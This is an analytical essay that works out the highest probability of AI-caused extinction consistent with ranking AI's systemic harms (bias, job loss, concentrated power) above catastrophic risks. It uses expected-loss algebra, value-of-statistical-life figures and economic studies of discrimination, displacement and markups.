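# The extinction probability implied by ranking AI's systemic harms first

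## The ranking and the formula for its probability cap

Artificial intelligence (AI) carries risks of very different sizes. Some are familiar from earlier technologies, such as biased decisions about loans and jobs, lost work, and too much power in the hands of a few companies or governments. Others are catastrophic, and the worst of these is human extinction. Some writers on AI policy put preventing extinction among the world's top priorities, while others hold that systemic harms, the large and diffuse social harms that fall short of catastrophe, matter more.

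A common way to compare risks is by expected loss, which is the size of a loss multiplied by its probability. Extinction would be such an enormous loss that even a small probability of it produces a large expected loss. Anyone who sets priorities by expected loss and ranks AI's systemic harms first must therefore think extinction improbable. The cap, which follows from simple algebra, is the highest probability of AI-caused extinction that still fits this ranking. With round figures, it is about 0.012% over twenty years, or 1 in 8,300.

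That figure is inferred from the ranking. No defender of the ranking has stated it, and the best-known defenders reject this kind of calculation altogether.

### The ranking in its authors' words

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, gave the ranking its best-known form in *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University in April 2025. They use "normal technology" to mean a powerful general-purpose tool, like electricity or the internet, whose effects spread over decades and which people can keep under control. They contrast this with the view of AI as something like a separate species, autonomous and perhaps superintelligent.

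The essay covers four sources of possible catastrophe: accidents, arms races, misuse, and misalignment, meaning AI that acts against the intent of its developer or user. It also lists eleven harms that fall short of catastrophe. Four concern work and fair treatment: entrenched discrimination, heavy job losses in particular occupations, worse working conditions, and rising inequality. The other seven concern power and public life: concentrated power, mass surveillance, support for authoritarian rule, democratic backsliding, a weaker free press, a polluted information ecosystem, and the loss of social trust. Narayanan and Kapoor call these harms "far more important" than the catastrophic risks, provided that AI does turn out to be normal technology.

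They rank systemic harms first because, in their view, people and organisations will use AI to advance their own interests, and AI will amplify instabilities that society already has. Their precedent is the Industrial Revolution, which brought rapid urbanisation, harsh working conditions and exploitation. They call harms of this sort extremely serious but doubt that such harms would threaten humanity's existence. A follow-up, *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, adds that "normal" does not mean mundane or predictable, and that both benefits and risks arise when people deploy AI, so most of the effort should go there.

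An earlier version of the ranking was more cautious. In May 2023 a group of AI researchers and company leaders signed a statement calling for the risk of extinction from AI to be treated as a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Lazar, Howard and Narayanan replied the same day, in *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?* (2023), that other AI risks "are as important, and are much more urgent". They thought most signatories themselves believed that runaway AI was some way off and depended on a scientific advance nobody could anticipate. They argued that existing systems were already causing harm, and that governments could act on that harm at once. Between 2023 and 2025, Narayanan's published position moved from "as important" to "far more important", although the later claim is conditional on AI being normal technology.

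### Three things that "more important" can mean

The plainest reading is about size: systemic harms have the larger expected loss. This is the reading that yields a cap directly.

Ranking systemic harms first might instead mean that the next dollar, or the next hour of a regulator's time, does more good when spent on them. This can be true even if extinction is the larger expected loss. Suppose $1 billion would remove 1% of a $10 trillion systemic loss, saving $100 billion, but only 0.001% of a $50 trillion expected loss from extinction, saving $500 million. A ranking by the next dollar also depends on the share of each loss that a given sum removes, so its cap on the probability of extinction can be far higher or lower than the cap from a ranking by expected loss.

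Ranking harms by urgency puts no limit on the probability of extinction unless the person ranking them also says how much would be lost by waiting. Someone can think extinction quite likely within the century and still want to begin with surveillance and job loss, on the grounds that those harms are under way and work on extinction can wait. Much of the case that Lazar and colleagues made in 2023 was about urgency, and that part implies no cap. Their words "as important" are different because they compare the size of the harms.

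Narayanan and Kapoor do not say which sense they mean. Their phrase most naturally refers to the size of the problem, but it comes just before a long discussion of what policymakers should do, so a reader could reasonably take it as advice about effort.

### Deriving the cap

Let p be the probability that AI causes extinction within some window, the period over which one counts both harms and probabilities. Twenty years is the window used throughout unless another is stated. Let E be the loss if extinction happens, and S the systemic loss to expect if it does not. The expected loss from extinction is pE. The expected systemic loss is (1 − p)S, because only a surviving society goes on suffering from bias or unemployment. Systemic harms have at least as large an expected loss as long as

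pE ≤ (1 − p)S.

Adding pS to both sides gives p(S + E) ≤ S, and so

p ≤ S / (S + E).

The right-hand side is the cap. When E is much larger than S, the cap is close to S/E because the S in the denominator makes little difference. This approximation fails when the two losses are of similar size. If systemic harms were as bad as extinction, the cap would be 50%, but S/E would be 100%.

The formula allows a higher extinction probability than the ranking does, for two reasons. First, it requires only that the systemic loss be at least as large as the expected loss from extinction, while Narayanan and Kapoor wrote "far more important". If "far more" means k times as large, the condition becomes p ≤ S/(S + kE), and setting k to ten lowers the cap to roughly a tenth of what it was. Second, the formula compares systemic harms with extinction alone, while the ranking puts them ahead of every catastrophic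 risk, including disasters that would leave survivors. Any expected loss from those disasters lowers the cap on extinction further.

The algebra is simple, and mistakes are much more likely in the inputs. Both losses have to be in the same unit, which can be dollars, deaths or life-years (one life-year is one year of one person's life). A wage loss in dollars and a death toll cannot go into the same fraction until someone converts one into the other's unit.

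The systemic loss and the extinction probability also have to cover the same period. A systemic loss of $10 trillion over twenty years averages $500 billion a year. Using that annual figure with a twenty-year probability of extinction would make the cap twenty times too low. If an analyst instead mistook the $10 trillion total for the loss in each year, the cap would be about twenty times too high.

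The harms in S must also be weighted by their probability. A wave of job losses that would cost $40 trillion and has a 25% chance of happening contributes $10 trillion to S. Comparing the full $40 trillion with a probability-weighted extinction loss would treat the job losses as certain.

Double counting is harder to spot. Lost wages can be counted under both "job losses" and "inequality". Concentrated power might raise the chance of extinction, in which case that part of the damage belongs in pE, not S. Double counting can also affect E. People's willingness to pay for their own survival already reflects the income and consumption they expect, so adding all future economic output to the value of their lives would count much of it twice.

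### The reference case

Economists convert deaths to dollars using the value of a statistical life (VSL), the rate at which people trade money for small reductions in their risk of death. If 100,000 people would each pay $100 to lower their own risk of dying by 1 in 100,000, together they would pay $10 million to prevent one death on average, so their VSL is $10 million. This figure adds up many small payments for small reductions in risk, so it isn't a price anyone has put on a particular person's life.

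Government agencies have long used the measure to judge safety and pollution rules, though the practice is under pressure in the United States. In January 2026, the Environmental Protection Agency decided to stop calculating the economic value of health benefits when it sets air pollution limits (Feldscher, 2026, *EPA will no longer consider health-related monetary benefits of reducing air pollution*). This decision about what the agency will count doesn't settle how much people would pay for a lower risk of death.

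The reference case takes a systemic loss of $10 trillion and 8.3 billion deaths at $10 million each. The extinction loss is then $83,000 trillion, and the cap is

10 / (10 + 83,000) ≈ 0.012%, or about 1 in 8,300.

Spread evenly over twenty years, this is about 1 chance in 166,000 per year.

An extinction loss of $83,000 trillion, hundreds of times what the world produces in a year, is easier to make sense of per person. A $10 trillion loss from systemic harms, shared among 8.3 billion people, is about $1,200 each, or $60 a year. Someone with a VSL of $10 million would also pay about $1,200 to escape a 1 in 8,300 risk of death. At the cap, the average person would therefore pay as much to be rid of the systemic harms as to be rid of the extinction risk. Population size cancels out of this comparison. In the reference case, E counts only each living person's interest in not dying, and includes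 nothing for future generations or for the loss of humanity as such.

Both inputs are round illustrations. The $10 trillion is not an estimate of what AI's systemic harms will cost, and $10 million a head is a rich-country figure applied to everyone on Earth. The cap moves almost in proportion to either of them:

| Systemic loss | Extinction loss $8,300 trillion | Extinction loss $83,000 trillion | Extinction loss $830,000 trillion |
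|---|---|---|---|
| $1 trillion | 0.012% | 0.0012% | 0.00012% |
| $10 trillion | 0.12% | 0.012% | 0.0012% |
| $100 trillion | 1.2% | 0.12% | 0.012% |

A tenfold larger systemic loss raises the cap tenfold, and a tenfold larger extinction loss lowers it tenfold. The largest cap in the table is about ten thousand times the smallest. Whether systemic harms cost $1 trillion or $100 trillion could therefore determine whether the ranking holds, but the difference between a cap of 0.012% and one of 0.015% is too small to be worth disputing.

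The timing of the losses matters less to the cap. Present value is what a future gain or loss is worth today, after discounting at some yearly rate. For example, $100 due in twenty years is worth about $55 today at a rate of 3% and about $26 at 7%. The choice of rate is disputed. Cordes (2026), in *Revision of Circular A-4 Is Warranted to Reflect the Advances in Scholarship*, describes a default of 7% in the US government's 2003 guidance on regulation and a proposed 1.7% in a 2023 draft revision, and would have preferred something like 3%. Over a twenty-year window, the choice of rate has little effect on the cap, because discounting shrinks both losses. If the systemic harms arrive evenly and extinction is equally likely in every year, the effect cancels almost exactly. If extinction could come only at the very end of the window, a 7% rate would roughly double the cap, to 0.025%. Both inputs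 in the reference case are already present values. Discounting matters much more when the sum includes people who are not yet born.

The ranking assumes that AI is normal technology, and that condition matters more than the discount rate. Narayanan and Kapoor present normal technology as the median outcome, and in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* they acknowledge that their whole thesis might be wrong. Strictly, the cap limits only the probability of extinction in a world where AI is normal technology. A government that wants to act on the ranking without knowing whether AI is normal technology faces a harder test, because the overall probability of extinction has to stay below the cap. Suppose it is 95% confident in the normal view, and sees no extinction risk if that view is right and a 1% risk if it is wrong. The overall probability is then 0.05%, four times the cap in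 the reference case.

### Break-even analysis

The cap applies an old regulatory technique, called break-even or threshold analysis, to the probability of extinction. Analysts use the technique when one quantity in a cost-benefit calculation is too uncertain to estimate. They work backwards from a decision to the value of that quantity that would justify it. Legal Planet's *Unquantified Benefits* (2022) presents this as one way to deal with a standing problem in the US, where regulators have relied on quantitative cost-benefit analysis for forty years even though economists admit that they cannot put numbers on some important benefits. Suppose a security rule costs $100 million and guards against an attack that would do $10 billion of damage. Nobody knows how far the rule lowers the chance of an attack, but it pays for itself if it lowers that chance by at least one percentage point, and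 officials can argue about whether that is plausible.

The 2003 version of Circular A-4, the guidance on regulatory analysis from the White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB), recommends a threshold analysis where benefits or costs that analysts cannot quantify are likely to be important. OMB replaced that version in November 2023, but an executive order in the Federal Register (2025) directed it to revoke the replacement and bring back the 2003 text. OMB did so in February 2025, according to *Comparing the Draft and Final Circular A-4*. Cordes, who had reviewed the draft revision for OMB, thinks the 2003 circular still gives useful guidance but could have been better. *Rescission and Reinstatement of Circular No. A-94* (Vought, 2025) also restored the 1992 text of the companion document on federal programmes. OMB's *Circular No. A-94 Revised* recommends benefit-cost analysis with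 net present value as the standard criterion.

Richard Posner, a US federal judge and legal scholar, applied much the same reasoning to catastrophes in his 2004 book *Catastrophe: Risk and Response*. In a talk reported in Reason's *What is Richard Posner So Afraid Of?*, he imagined a bioterrorist plague that kills 100 million Americans. He valued the loss at $1 quadrillion, counting $7 million per life plus $300 trillion for pain and suffering. The federal government was spending $2 billion a year on research against such an attack, and dividing the spending by the loss gives an "implied" annual probability of 1 in 500,000. Posner thought the true probability was much higher, so he concluded that the country was spending too little. For an asteroid strike that kills 1.5 billion people, he got an implied annual probability of 1 in 769 million, while astronomers' estimates ranged from 1 in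 100 million to 1 in 50 million.

The Reason reporter objected to the $2 billion figure because intelligence work, military action against terrorists and ordinary biotechnology also give some protection against a plague. The reporter guessed that counting them would put the implied probability between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 10,000. That is 50 to 500 times Posner's figure, and the whole difference comes from what is counted in the numerator.

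A harsher verdict came from the legal scholar Edward Parson. Parson (2007), in *The Big One*, found it persuasive that each of Posner's risks deserved more attention, but thought the arguments that carried the conclusion were specific to each risk. The general framework, in Parson's judgement, was thin and unevenly applied, and a consistent version would have to face fundamental problems that Posner had left alone. Parson did not object to expected loss as such. The review itself gives an expected toll from asteroids of 1,000 to 10,000 deaths a year, almost all of it from the largest and rarest impacts, though in a typical year asteroids kill nobody. (Posner had considered superintelligent machines for the book too, and set them aside as decades of scientific advance away.)

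The cap avoids one weakness of Posner's method. Dividing spending by loss gives a meaningful probability only if the spending would remove the whole risk, which $2 billion of research plainly would not. The cap compares two losses, so it needs no assumption about what spending achieves. But the reporter's complaint still applies, because S takes the place of Posner's $2 billion. If S leaves out half of the systemic harms, the cap will be about half as high as it should be.

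## What bias and job loss would cost

Nobody has measured the total harm from AI's systemic effects, so S has to come from estimates of similar harms with older causes. Bias and job loss are a sensible place to start, because economists have studied unequal treatment and mass layoffs for decades, mostly in the United States. Each estimate gives a cap for one harm alone, with the extinction loss still at $83,000 trillion. Because the caps are so small, the cap for two harms together is close to the sum of their separate caps.

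### A price for unequal health

Some of the largest figures come from health. *The Economic Burden of Racial, Ethnic, and Educational Health Inequities* (LaVeist, Pérez-Stable and colleagues, 2023) estimated what the United States loses in a year to extra medical care, lost work and early deaths because some groups are sicker and die younger than others. For racial and ethnic minorities, the total in 2018 was $421 billion or $451 billion, depending on the survey. Black Americans bore 69% of it because so many died early, according to Tulane University's summary. *From Vision to Action*, a health-equity plan for the National Bleeding Disorders Foundation, reports that the paper's total for adults without a four-year college degree was as high as $978 billion. *Inequalities in health* cites an older estimate that racial and ethnic health inequalities cost $1.24 trillion from 2003 to 2006, or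 about $310 billion a year.

Adding the two totals for 2018 would count some losses twice, because many people belong to both groups. The totals also cover more than discrimination. LaVeist and colleagues attribute the inequities to economic, social and environmental risks and to poor access to care, and biased decisions account for only part of these. But the totals leave out discrimination in hiring, lending and policing, and they cover only the United States.

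A burden of $1 trillion a year is therefore a round stand-in, close to the education figure and a little over twice the racial and ethnic one. Suppose AI is responsible for 5% of it in every year of the twenty-year window. Then S is $1 trillion × 5% × 20 = $1 trillion, and the cap is

1 / (1 + 83,000) ≈ 0.0012%, or about 1 in 83,000.

At $10 million per death, a loss of $1 trillion is equivalent to 100,000 deaths. If each death takes away forty years of life, that is about 4 million life-years.

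The burden and AI's share of it are disputable, so the table below varies both. Its last column assumes that the rest of the world bears a burden in proportion to its output, which makes the world's total about four times America's.

| AI's share of the burden | US racial and ethnic burden, $451 billion a year | Round figure, $1 trillion a year | Worldwide guess, $4 trillion a year |
|---|---|---|---|
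| 5% | 0.00054% | 0.0012% | 0.0048% |
| 25% | 0.0027% | 0.0060% | 0.024% |
| 100% | 0.011% | 0.024% | 0.096% |

The bottom row includes all the unequal health in question as harm caused by AI, though most of it existed long before AI did. Even so, the cap is below 0.1%. Someone who thinks that bias alone outweighs a 1% risk of extinction would have to define the harm much more broadly or use a much lower value for E.

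### How much of the harm AI adds

The 5% is an assumption, and the best-known case of a biased algorithm shows why the true share is hard to find. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer et al., 2019) examined a commercial program that affected millions of people, of a kind that US health systems used to pick patients for extra help. At the same risk score, Black patients were considerably sicker than White patients. The program predicted the cost of a patient's care instead of how ill the patient was, and because Black patients had worse access to care, less was spent on them than on equally sick White patients. Correcting this bias would have raised the proportion of Black patients among those getting extra help from 17.7% to 46.5%.

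The biased program did great harm compared with a corrected one. But the share in the worked example depends on comparing the biased program with what the hospitals would have done without it. The program added little harm if doctors choosing by hand would have passed over the same patients, but a lot if they would have noticed who was sickest. If the hospitals had used the corrected version from the start, AI might have reduced the unfairness they began with, which would have made its contribution to S negative.

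The program also passed on a bias that it did not create. Unequal access to care skewed spending, the spending data skewed the program's predictions, and the predictions steered help away from Black patients. That last step required both the unequal access and the program, so blaming each cause for all the harm that would vanish without it would count the same harm twice. The useful measure for setting priorities in AI policy is the extra harm that AI causes compared with a world without it. A count of all unfair decisions that involve a computer will be much larger, and it will grow as more decisions move to computers even if none of them becomes less fair.

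The case is seven years old and concerns a simple cost predictor, not the language models and agents now in use. It shows that one design mistake can spread through a whole industry, but it gives no basis for the 5% figure.

Job losses from AI could also be unequal. In high-income countries, nearly one in ten employed women work in the occupations most exposed to AI automation, compared with 3.5% of men, according to International Business Times' *AI Could Change The Job Market Forever* (2026). If those jobs disappear, the lost pay can be counted under bias or job loss, but not both.

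### Lifetime pay after a mass layoff

Davis and von Wachter (2011), in *Recessions and the Costs of Job Loss*, used US Social Security records from 1974 to 2008 to follow workers who lost stable jobs. Their main sample was men aged 50 or younger who had worked at least three years for an employer of 50 or more people, and who left while it was making a lasting cut of at least 30% to its workforce. They compared these men's later earnings with those of similar men who kept their jobs, adjusting for fixed differences between individuals and general trends in pay. They then added up the shortfall over twenty years, discounted at 5% a year.

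On average the men lost 1.71 years of their earlier pay, or about 12% of what they would otherwise have earned. The loss was 1.4 years when national unemployment was below 6% and 2.8 years when it was above 8%. Women lost 1.5 years on average. Most of these workers found new jobs, but at lower pay or with fewer hours, and the gap closed slowly. Men displaced in a recession were still earning 15% to 20% less than their peers ten to twenty years later.

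Suppose AI displaces 100 million workers worldwide over the window, each earning $20,000 a year. If each loses between 1.4 and 2.8 years of pay, the total loss is $2.8 trillion to $5.6 trillion, and the cap is 0.0034% to 0.0067%, or between 1 in 30,000 and 1 in 15,000.

The Hamilton Project, an economic policy group at the Brookings Institution, did the same kind of calculation after the recession of 2007 to 2009. It multiplied almost 7 million displaced American workers by a loss of $112,100 each, for a total of $774 billion over 25 years.

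The multiples in the worked example match the paper's, but the $20,000 figure for average pay worldwide is an assumption. The American men earned about $45,000 a year in 2000 dollars. It is a guess that a factory worker in Vietnam or a clerk in Nigeria would lose the same number of years' pay, and even in Europe the losses vary a good deal by country.

Davis and von Wachter also write that many job losses, perhaps most, involve little financial loss or hardship. American employers were laying off about 9 million people a quarter at the time, and most of those people had not lost a long-held job in a mass layoff. Forecasts that AI will "eliminate" some number of jobs usually cover job losses in this broad sense, so multiplying that number by 1.4 to 2.8 years of pay treats every loss as if it were a long-held job lost in a mass layoff.

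Whether 1.4 or 2.8 is the better estimate depends on when the layoffs happen. *AI could displace one in 11 workers, Goldman says* (Lichtenberg, 2026) describes a study by Goldman Sachs economist Joseph Briggs, who found that companies have mostly waited for recessions to lay off workers replaced by automation. In 25 occupations disrupted by earlier technologies, each percentage point rise in national unemployment was accompanied by an extra 4% fall in employment over five years. If AI follows that pattern, most displaced workers will be looking for work during a recession, when jobs are scarce, and 2.8 is the better estimate.

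### Years of life

Displacement also shortens lives. Sullivan and von Wachter (2009), in *Job Displacement and Mortality*, matched the work histories of men in Pennsylvania to death records up to 2006. The men had stayed with one main employer from 1974 to 1979, and some lost their jobs in the mass layoffs of the early and mid-1980s. The displaced men's death rate was 50% to 100% higher than otherwise expected in the year after displacement, and still 10% to 15% higher twenty years later. If that gap lasted for life, a man displaced at 40 would die 1.0 to 1.5 years earlier.

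Selective firing is unlikely to explain the increase in deaths. Employers might have dismissed their least healthy workers, which would produce the same pattern even if job loss had no effect on health. But when Sullivan and von Wachter compared everyone at the shrinking firms, including the men who kept their jobs, with everyone at stable firms, the increase remained.

If each of the 100 million workers loses one year of life, the total loss is 100 million life-years. Extinction would take away roughly 330 billion life-years, assuming that people now alive have forty years left on average, so the cap on the probability of extinction is 0.03% on this measure. That is about 4.5 to 9 times the cap from lost pay. Spreading a $10 million value of a statistical life over forty years gives $250,000 per life-year, so a year of life for 100 million people is worth $25 trillion, while their lost pay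 is at most $5.6 trillion. Counting both the lost years and the lost pay gives a cap of 0.033% to 0.037%.

One year each is probably too high for a worldwide average. The Pennsylvania men were long-serving workers in a region in a very severe recession, and Davis and von Wachter call the result "a very bad case scenario". Men displaced near retirement suffered little long-term effect. Results from Europe are mixed. In *Does Job Loss Shorten Life?*, Eliason and Storrie (2009) found that men's death rates rose by 44% in the four years after plant closures in Sweden, but a Finnish study that Sullivan and von Wachter cite found no such effect. If the average loss were three months, the life-years would be worth about $6 trillion and the cap, including lost pay, would be 0.011% to 0.014%.

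Sullivan and von Wachter point out that adding lost earnings to the value of lost years of life may count some of the loss twice. If people die earlier because they have less to spend on their health, the lost earnings already include the loss from dying earlier. If they die earlier because of stress or lost status, the shorter life is a separate loss. Sullivan and von Wachter suggest multiplying the value of the lost years by a number between 0 and 1 before adding it, and think the right number is closer to 1, since people pay for little of their own health care directly.

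They valued the 1.5 years of life lost at $100,000 per man, less than the $200,000 in lost pay. They used a VSL of $5 million, and the $100,000 implies that they spread it over a lifespan of about 75 years. Spread over the 35 or so years that a man of 40 has left, the same VSL makes 1.5 years worth about $214,000, slightly more than the lost pay. So the health effects of job loss are too large to leave out of S, although their size depends on the convention used to price a year of life.

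### How far the evidence of 2026 supports 100 million

Senate HELP Committee Minority Staff's *The Big Tech Oligarchs War Against Workers* (2025) reports that AI and automation could replace nearly 100 million US jobs within ten years. The staff, who work for Senator Bernie Sanders, had asked ChatGPT to go through federal job descriptions and predict which tasks machines could do. According to Axios' *AI could erase 100 million U.S. jobs, Senate Dem report finds* (2025), ChatGPT predicted that machines could take over 47% of jobs in trucking, 64% in accounting and 89% in fast food. These figures are a chatbot's estimate of what is technically possible. They don't cover whether employers would find the change worthwhile or what would happen to the workers, and the US total doesn't support a worldwide estimate of the same size.

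No wave of layoffs had arrived by late 2026. *The AI layoff wave never arrived in 2026* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that new US unemployment claims averaged 195,000 a week in early November, the lowest four-week average on record. *California AI-Unemployment Tracker (CAIT)* (Hyman, von Wachter and colleagues, 2026) found no statewide surge in claims from AI-exposed occupations, though claims rose among college-educated workers in those occupations, in the San Francisco Bay Area and in technology. *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates* (Fairlie and Wu, 2026) found no significant rise in unemployment among new graduates that summer, even after counting people who wanted a job but had stopped looking. Yale's Budget Lab found no clear link between AI use and employment in an October analysis, according to *Economists Test AI as Effects on Research Jobs Remain Unclear*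 (EconoTimes, 2026).

The damage seems to be in hiring. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, used payroll records covering millions of US workers up to June 2026. Employment of people aged 22 to 25 in AI-exposed occupations was 19% lower than if it had kept pace with employment of their peers in less exposed work. Experienced workers showed no such gap. The gap came mostly from fewer hires rather than more departures, and it had widened steadily for a year. Kaymak (2026), in *Job Finding and Unemployment in the Age of AI*, an analysis for the Federal Reserve Bank of Cleveland, likewise found that unemployment has risen more in exposed occupations since late 2022 because people there take longer to find new work, not because they lose jobs faster.

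Estimates of how many jobs AI has eliminated depend on how one separates its effect from other causes. Researchers from the Burning Glass Institute and the group RAISE US found 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs in the United States than the pre-pandemic trend would predict. That gap includes the effects of every cause, and *1m+ missing jobs* (Irwin and Brown, 2026) reports the researchers' caution that higher interest rates and the end of a hiring boom may account for part of it.

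Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen compare exposed with less exposed occupations, which removes causes that affect all jobs alike, and they checked that interest rates and technology firms did not explain the gap. But the 19% gap between the two groups doesn't measure how many jobs were lost. If a young person who would have become a programmer becomes a nurse instead, the gap grows and total employment does not change. The gap also shrinks when they control for education, and some of the divergence began before generative AI, so they present it as an early indicator, not a causal estimate.

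The SmarterArticles blog post *AI and the Jobs Never Posted* (2026) cites a YouGov survey of 1,250 American workers in which about 3% said they had lost a job to AI since 2023 and about 9% credited AI with a promotion. Taken at face value, 3% would be about 5 million people, more than three times the shortfall in white-collar jobs. However, workers often don't know why they lost a job, and they can't report jobs that employers never advertised.

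None of these counts comes near 100 million, and they involve a different harm from the one in the worked example. Davis and von Wachter's multiples describe people who lost jobs they had held for years. A graduate who spends an extra six months looking for a first job loses something too, possibly for a long time, but the data behind those multiples don't measure that loss.

Briggs estimates that AI could displace up to 9% of workers in the United States, about 15 million people over a decade, as it raises productivity by 15%. At the average loss per worker that Davis and von Wachter measured, adjusted for prices nearly doubling since 2000, the total would be about $2.2 trillion, which caps the implied extinction probability at 0.0027%. The forecast also covers other developed economies. If they and the United States together employ about 600 million people, 9% is 54 million, so reaching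 100 million would take another 46 million in poorer countries, where fewer workers are exposed. According to RYT9 (2026), a Thai news site, the International Labour Organization found that 3.3% of South-East Asian workers are in the most exposed occupations and that there is little sign of mass job cuts.

The displacement of 100 million workers over twenty years is possible, but it is towards the high end of what the forecasts support. Employment data don't yet show anything like it, though they cover only four years of a technology that is still improving quickly, so they can't rule it out. S should therefore include the cost of this scenario multiplied by its probability.

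### Transfers, offsetting gains and unequal incomes

The estimates so far include what workers lose but not what others gain. Suppose an employer replaces a clerk who earns $20,000 a year with an AI system that does the same work for $5,000, and the clerk finds another job at $16,000. The clerk loses $4,000 a year and the employer gains $15,000, though the employer's gain passes to customers if competition forces prices down. Either way, society gains $11,000 a year, but a study of displaced workers would record only the clerk's loss.

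Job loss from AI might therefore be a net benefit once productivity gains are counted. A 15% rise in productivity would be worth trillions of dollars a year in the United States alone, far more than the lost pay of 15 million workers spread over two decades. If S measured AI's net economic harm, it could be negative, and then no probability of extinction would be consistent with ranking job loss first.

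Whether to use the net or the gross loss depends on what policy can do. If the only way to prevent the displacement were to give up AI, the gains would be lost too, and the net figure would be right. If retraining, wage insurance or slower adoption in some trades can protect workers and keep most of the gains, the avoidable harm is close to the gross figure. People who rank systemic harms first usually want policies like these, so the gross figure is fairer to use for them. But it counts money that moves from workers to shareholders as if it were destroyed.

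A transfer of money can still do harm, because money is worth more to people who have less. Economists often assume that the value of an extra dollar is inversely proportional to income, so a dollar is worth three times as much to someone on $20,000 as to someone on $60,000. Moving a dollar from the poorer person to the richer one then destroys two thirds of its value, even though no money disappears.

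The reference case is also lopsided because it applies a rich-country value to every life but takes displaced workers' lost wages at face value. Giving those wages triple weight would raise the loss to between $8.4 trillion and $16.8 trillion, and the cap to between 0.010% and 0.020%.

*Thoughts on AI's Impact on the Labor Market, as of October 2026* (Berger, 2026) shows why the two accounts can differ so much. Berger, a labour economist, is reasonably confident that AI will not cause lasting mass unemployment, and equally confident that it will cause large and often unpleasant disruption, with falling wages and costly moves for the people affected. Both can happen together, because the disruption would barely show up in unemployment statistics even though the people going through it would feel its full effects.

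### Harms without a price

Some losses have no agreed value. A patient passed over by a biased program suffers an injustice even if the missed appointment would have changed nothing. People who lose their trade may lose standing and purpose along with their pay. Davis and von Wachter also found that fear of losing one's job rises quickly when the labour market weakens, which spreads the harm of layoffs to people who keep their jobs. They cite evidence that a parent's job loss sets back children's schooling. The figure of 1.4 to 2.8 years of pay includes none of these losses.

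Leaving such harms out values them at zero, which is surely wrong. We can instead calculate how large they would have to be to raise the cap to 1%. Solving S / (S + 83,000) = 0.01, with S in trillions of dollars, gives about $838 trillion. That is about seven years of world output, at roughly $120 trillion a year. It comes to about $101,000 per person over the window, or $5,000 a year, which is more than a third of average output per head.

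Job loss alone could hardly cause a loss that large. At $56,000 of lost pay per worker, the upper figure in the worked example, 15 billion workers would have to lose their jobs, which is more people than exist. If each worker also lost a year of life, valued at $250,000, the number would fall to 2.7 billion, or about three quarters of the world's workforce.

Some groups have borne a burden of more than $5,000 a year per person. LaVeist and colleagues' estimates for 2018 come to $12,351 for each American Indian or Alaska Native person and $23,225 for each Native Hawaiian or Pacific Islander. This burden includes early deaths and has many causes besides discrimination. For bias and job loss to justify a 1% cap, AI would have to impose a burden of about $5,000 a year, two fifths of the first estimate, on every person in the world for twenty years.

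## What concentrated market and political power would cost

Concentrated power can affect everyone, because everyone buys things and lives under some government. Bias and job loss fall heavily on some people and spare others, which limits the total harm they do. Concentrated power could also become permanent, and the harm might then be comparable to extinction.

### Harberger's estimate and its successors

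A firm with little competition charges more than its goods cost to make. Most of the extra money is a transfer from buyers to the firm's owners. But some people who would have paid more than the product cost to make no longer buy it, and nobody gains what they lose. On a supply and demand diagram, this loss is a triangle whose height is the excess price and whose base is the lost sales, so it grows with the square of the excess price. If a 1% rise in price cuts sales by 1%, a price 10% too high destroys about 0.5% of the value of sales, and a price 20% too high destroys about 2%.

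The classic attempt to add up these triangles is Harberger's 1954 paper *Monopoly and Resource Allocation* (reprinted 2009). It used the profit rates of 73 American manufacturing industries from 1924 to 1928. An industry with above-average returns was charging too much and producing too little, and one with below-average returns was doing the opposite. Harberger assumed constant costs and the same 1% fall in sales for each 1% rise in price. Equalizing returns would have required moving about 1.5% of the economy's resources and would have made consumers better off by less than 0.1% of national income. Of that gain, the part due to monopoly was at most a thirteenth of 1% of national income. Harberger was "amazed at this result", having tried at each step to make the estimate large.

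Modern estimates are about a hundred times larger. Baqaee and Farhi (2017), in *Productivity and Misallocation in General Equilibrium*, found that removing markups, the gap between prices and costs, would raise US productivity by about 15%, or 10% to 25% depending on whose markup data they used. Their estimate is larger partly because they had data on individual firms, while Harberger had only industry averages, and markups vary more within industries than between them. Buyers also switch between rival brands more readily than between cars and cereal, so a difference in markups between rivals misdirects more production than the same difference between industries. Accounting for what firms buy from one another almost triples the estimated loss.

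*How Costly Are Markups?* (Edmond, Midrigan and Xu, 2018) also found large costs, but for a different reason. In its model, people would gain the equivalent of 6.6% more consumption if an average markup of 15% disappeared, and 18.9% if the average were 25%. About three quarters of the first figure comes from the average markup itself, which acts like a sales tax on the whole economy and discourages work and investment. Harberger's method could not detect this because it compared each industry with the average, so a markup common to all industries cancelled out.

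The two modern papers disagree about misallocation, the loss from too little production in some firms and too much in others. In the main version of Edmond and colleagues' model, misallocation lowers productivity by only about 0.8%. They count only the markup differences that go with firm size, while Baqaee and Farhi count all of them. *How Costly Are Markups?* (Edmond, Midrigan and Xu, 2023), the published version, uses census data on manufacturers and concludes more cautiously that the costs "can be large".

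Applied to the whole world for twenty years, with output at $120 trillion a year, these estimates give very different caps:

| Source of the yearly loss | Share of world output | Loss over twenty years | Cap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harberger, rounded up | 0.1% | $2.4 trillion | 0.003% |
| Worked example | 1% | $24 trillion | 0.03% |
| Edmond and colleagues, 15% markup | 6.6% | $158 trillion | 0.19% |
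| Baqaee and Farhi | 15% | $360 trillion | 0.43% |
| Edmond and colleagues, 25% markup | 18.9% | $454 trillion | 0.54% |

The table applies American figures to every country. It also treats losses of consumption as losses of output, which somewhat overstates the lost output. The larger estimates are also uncertain. Baqaee and Farhi had no data on which firm buys from which, so they used industry averages, and they ask readers to interpret their exact numbers with care. They also ignore the possibility that lower markups would discourage new firms and inventions. Edmond and colleagues treat markups partly as the reward for earlier investment, and regard their 18.9% estimate as an upper bound.

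More importantly, only the worked example is about AI. The other rows give the cost of all market power, most of which has nothing to do with AI. The worked example assumes a loss of 1%, about $1.2 trillion a year. Edmond and colleagues' two estimates fit a rule that the loss grows with the square of the markup. Under that rule, a rise in the average markup from 15% to 16% costs about 0.9% of consumption, so AI would have to raise markups worldwide by a little over one percentage point to do $24 trillion of damage. If AI raised them by ten points, from 15% to 25%, the cap would be at most 0.35%.

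### Whether AI is concentrating markets

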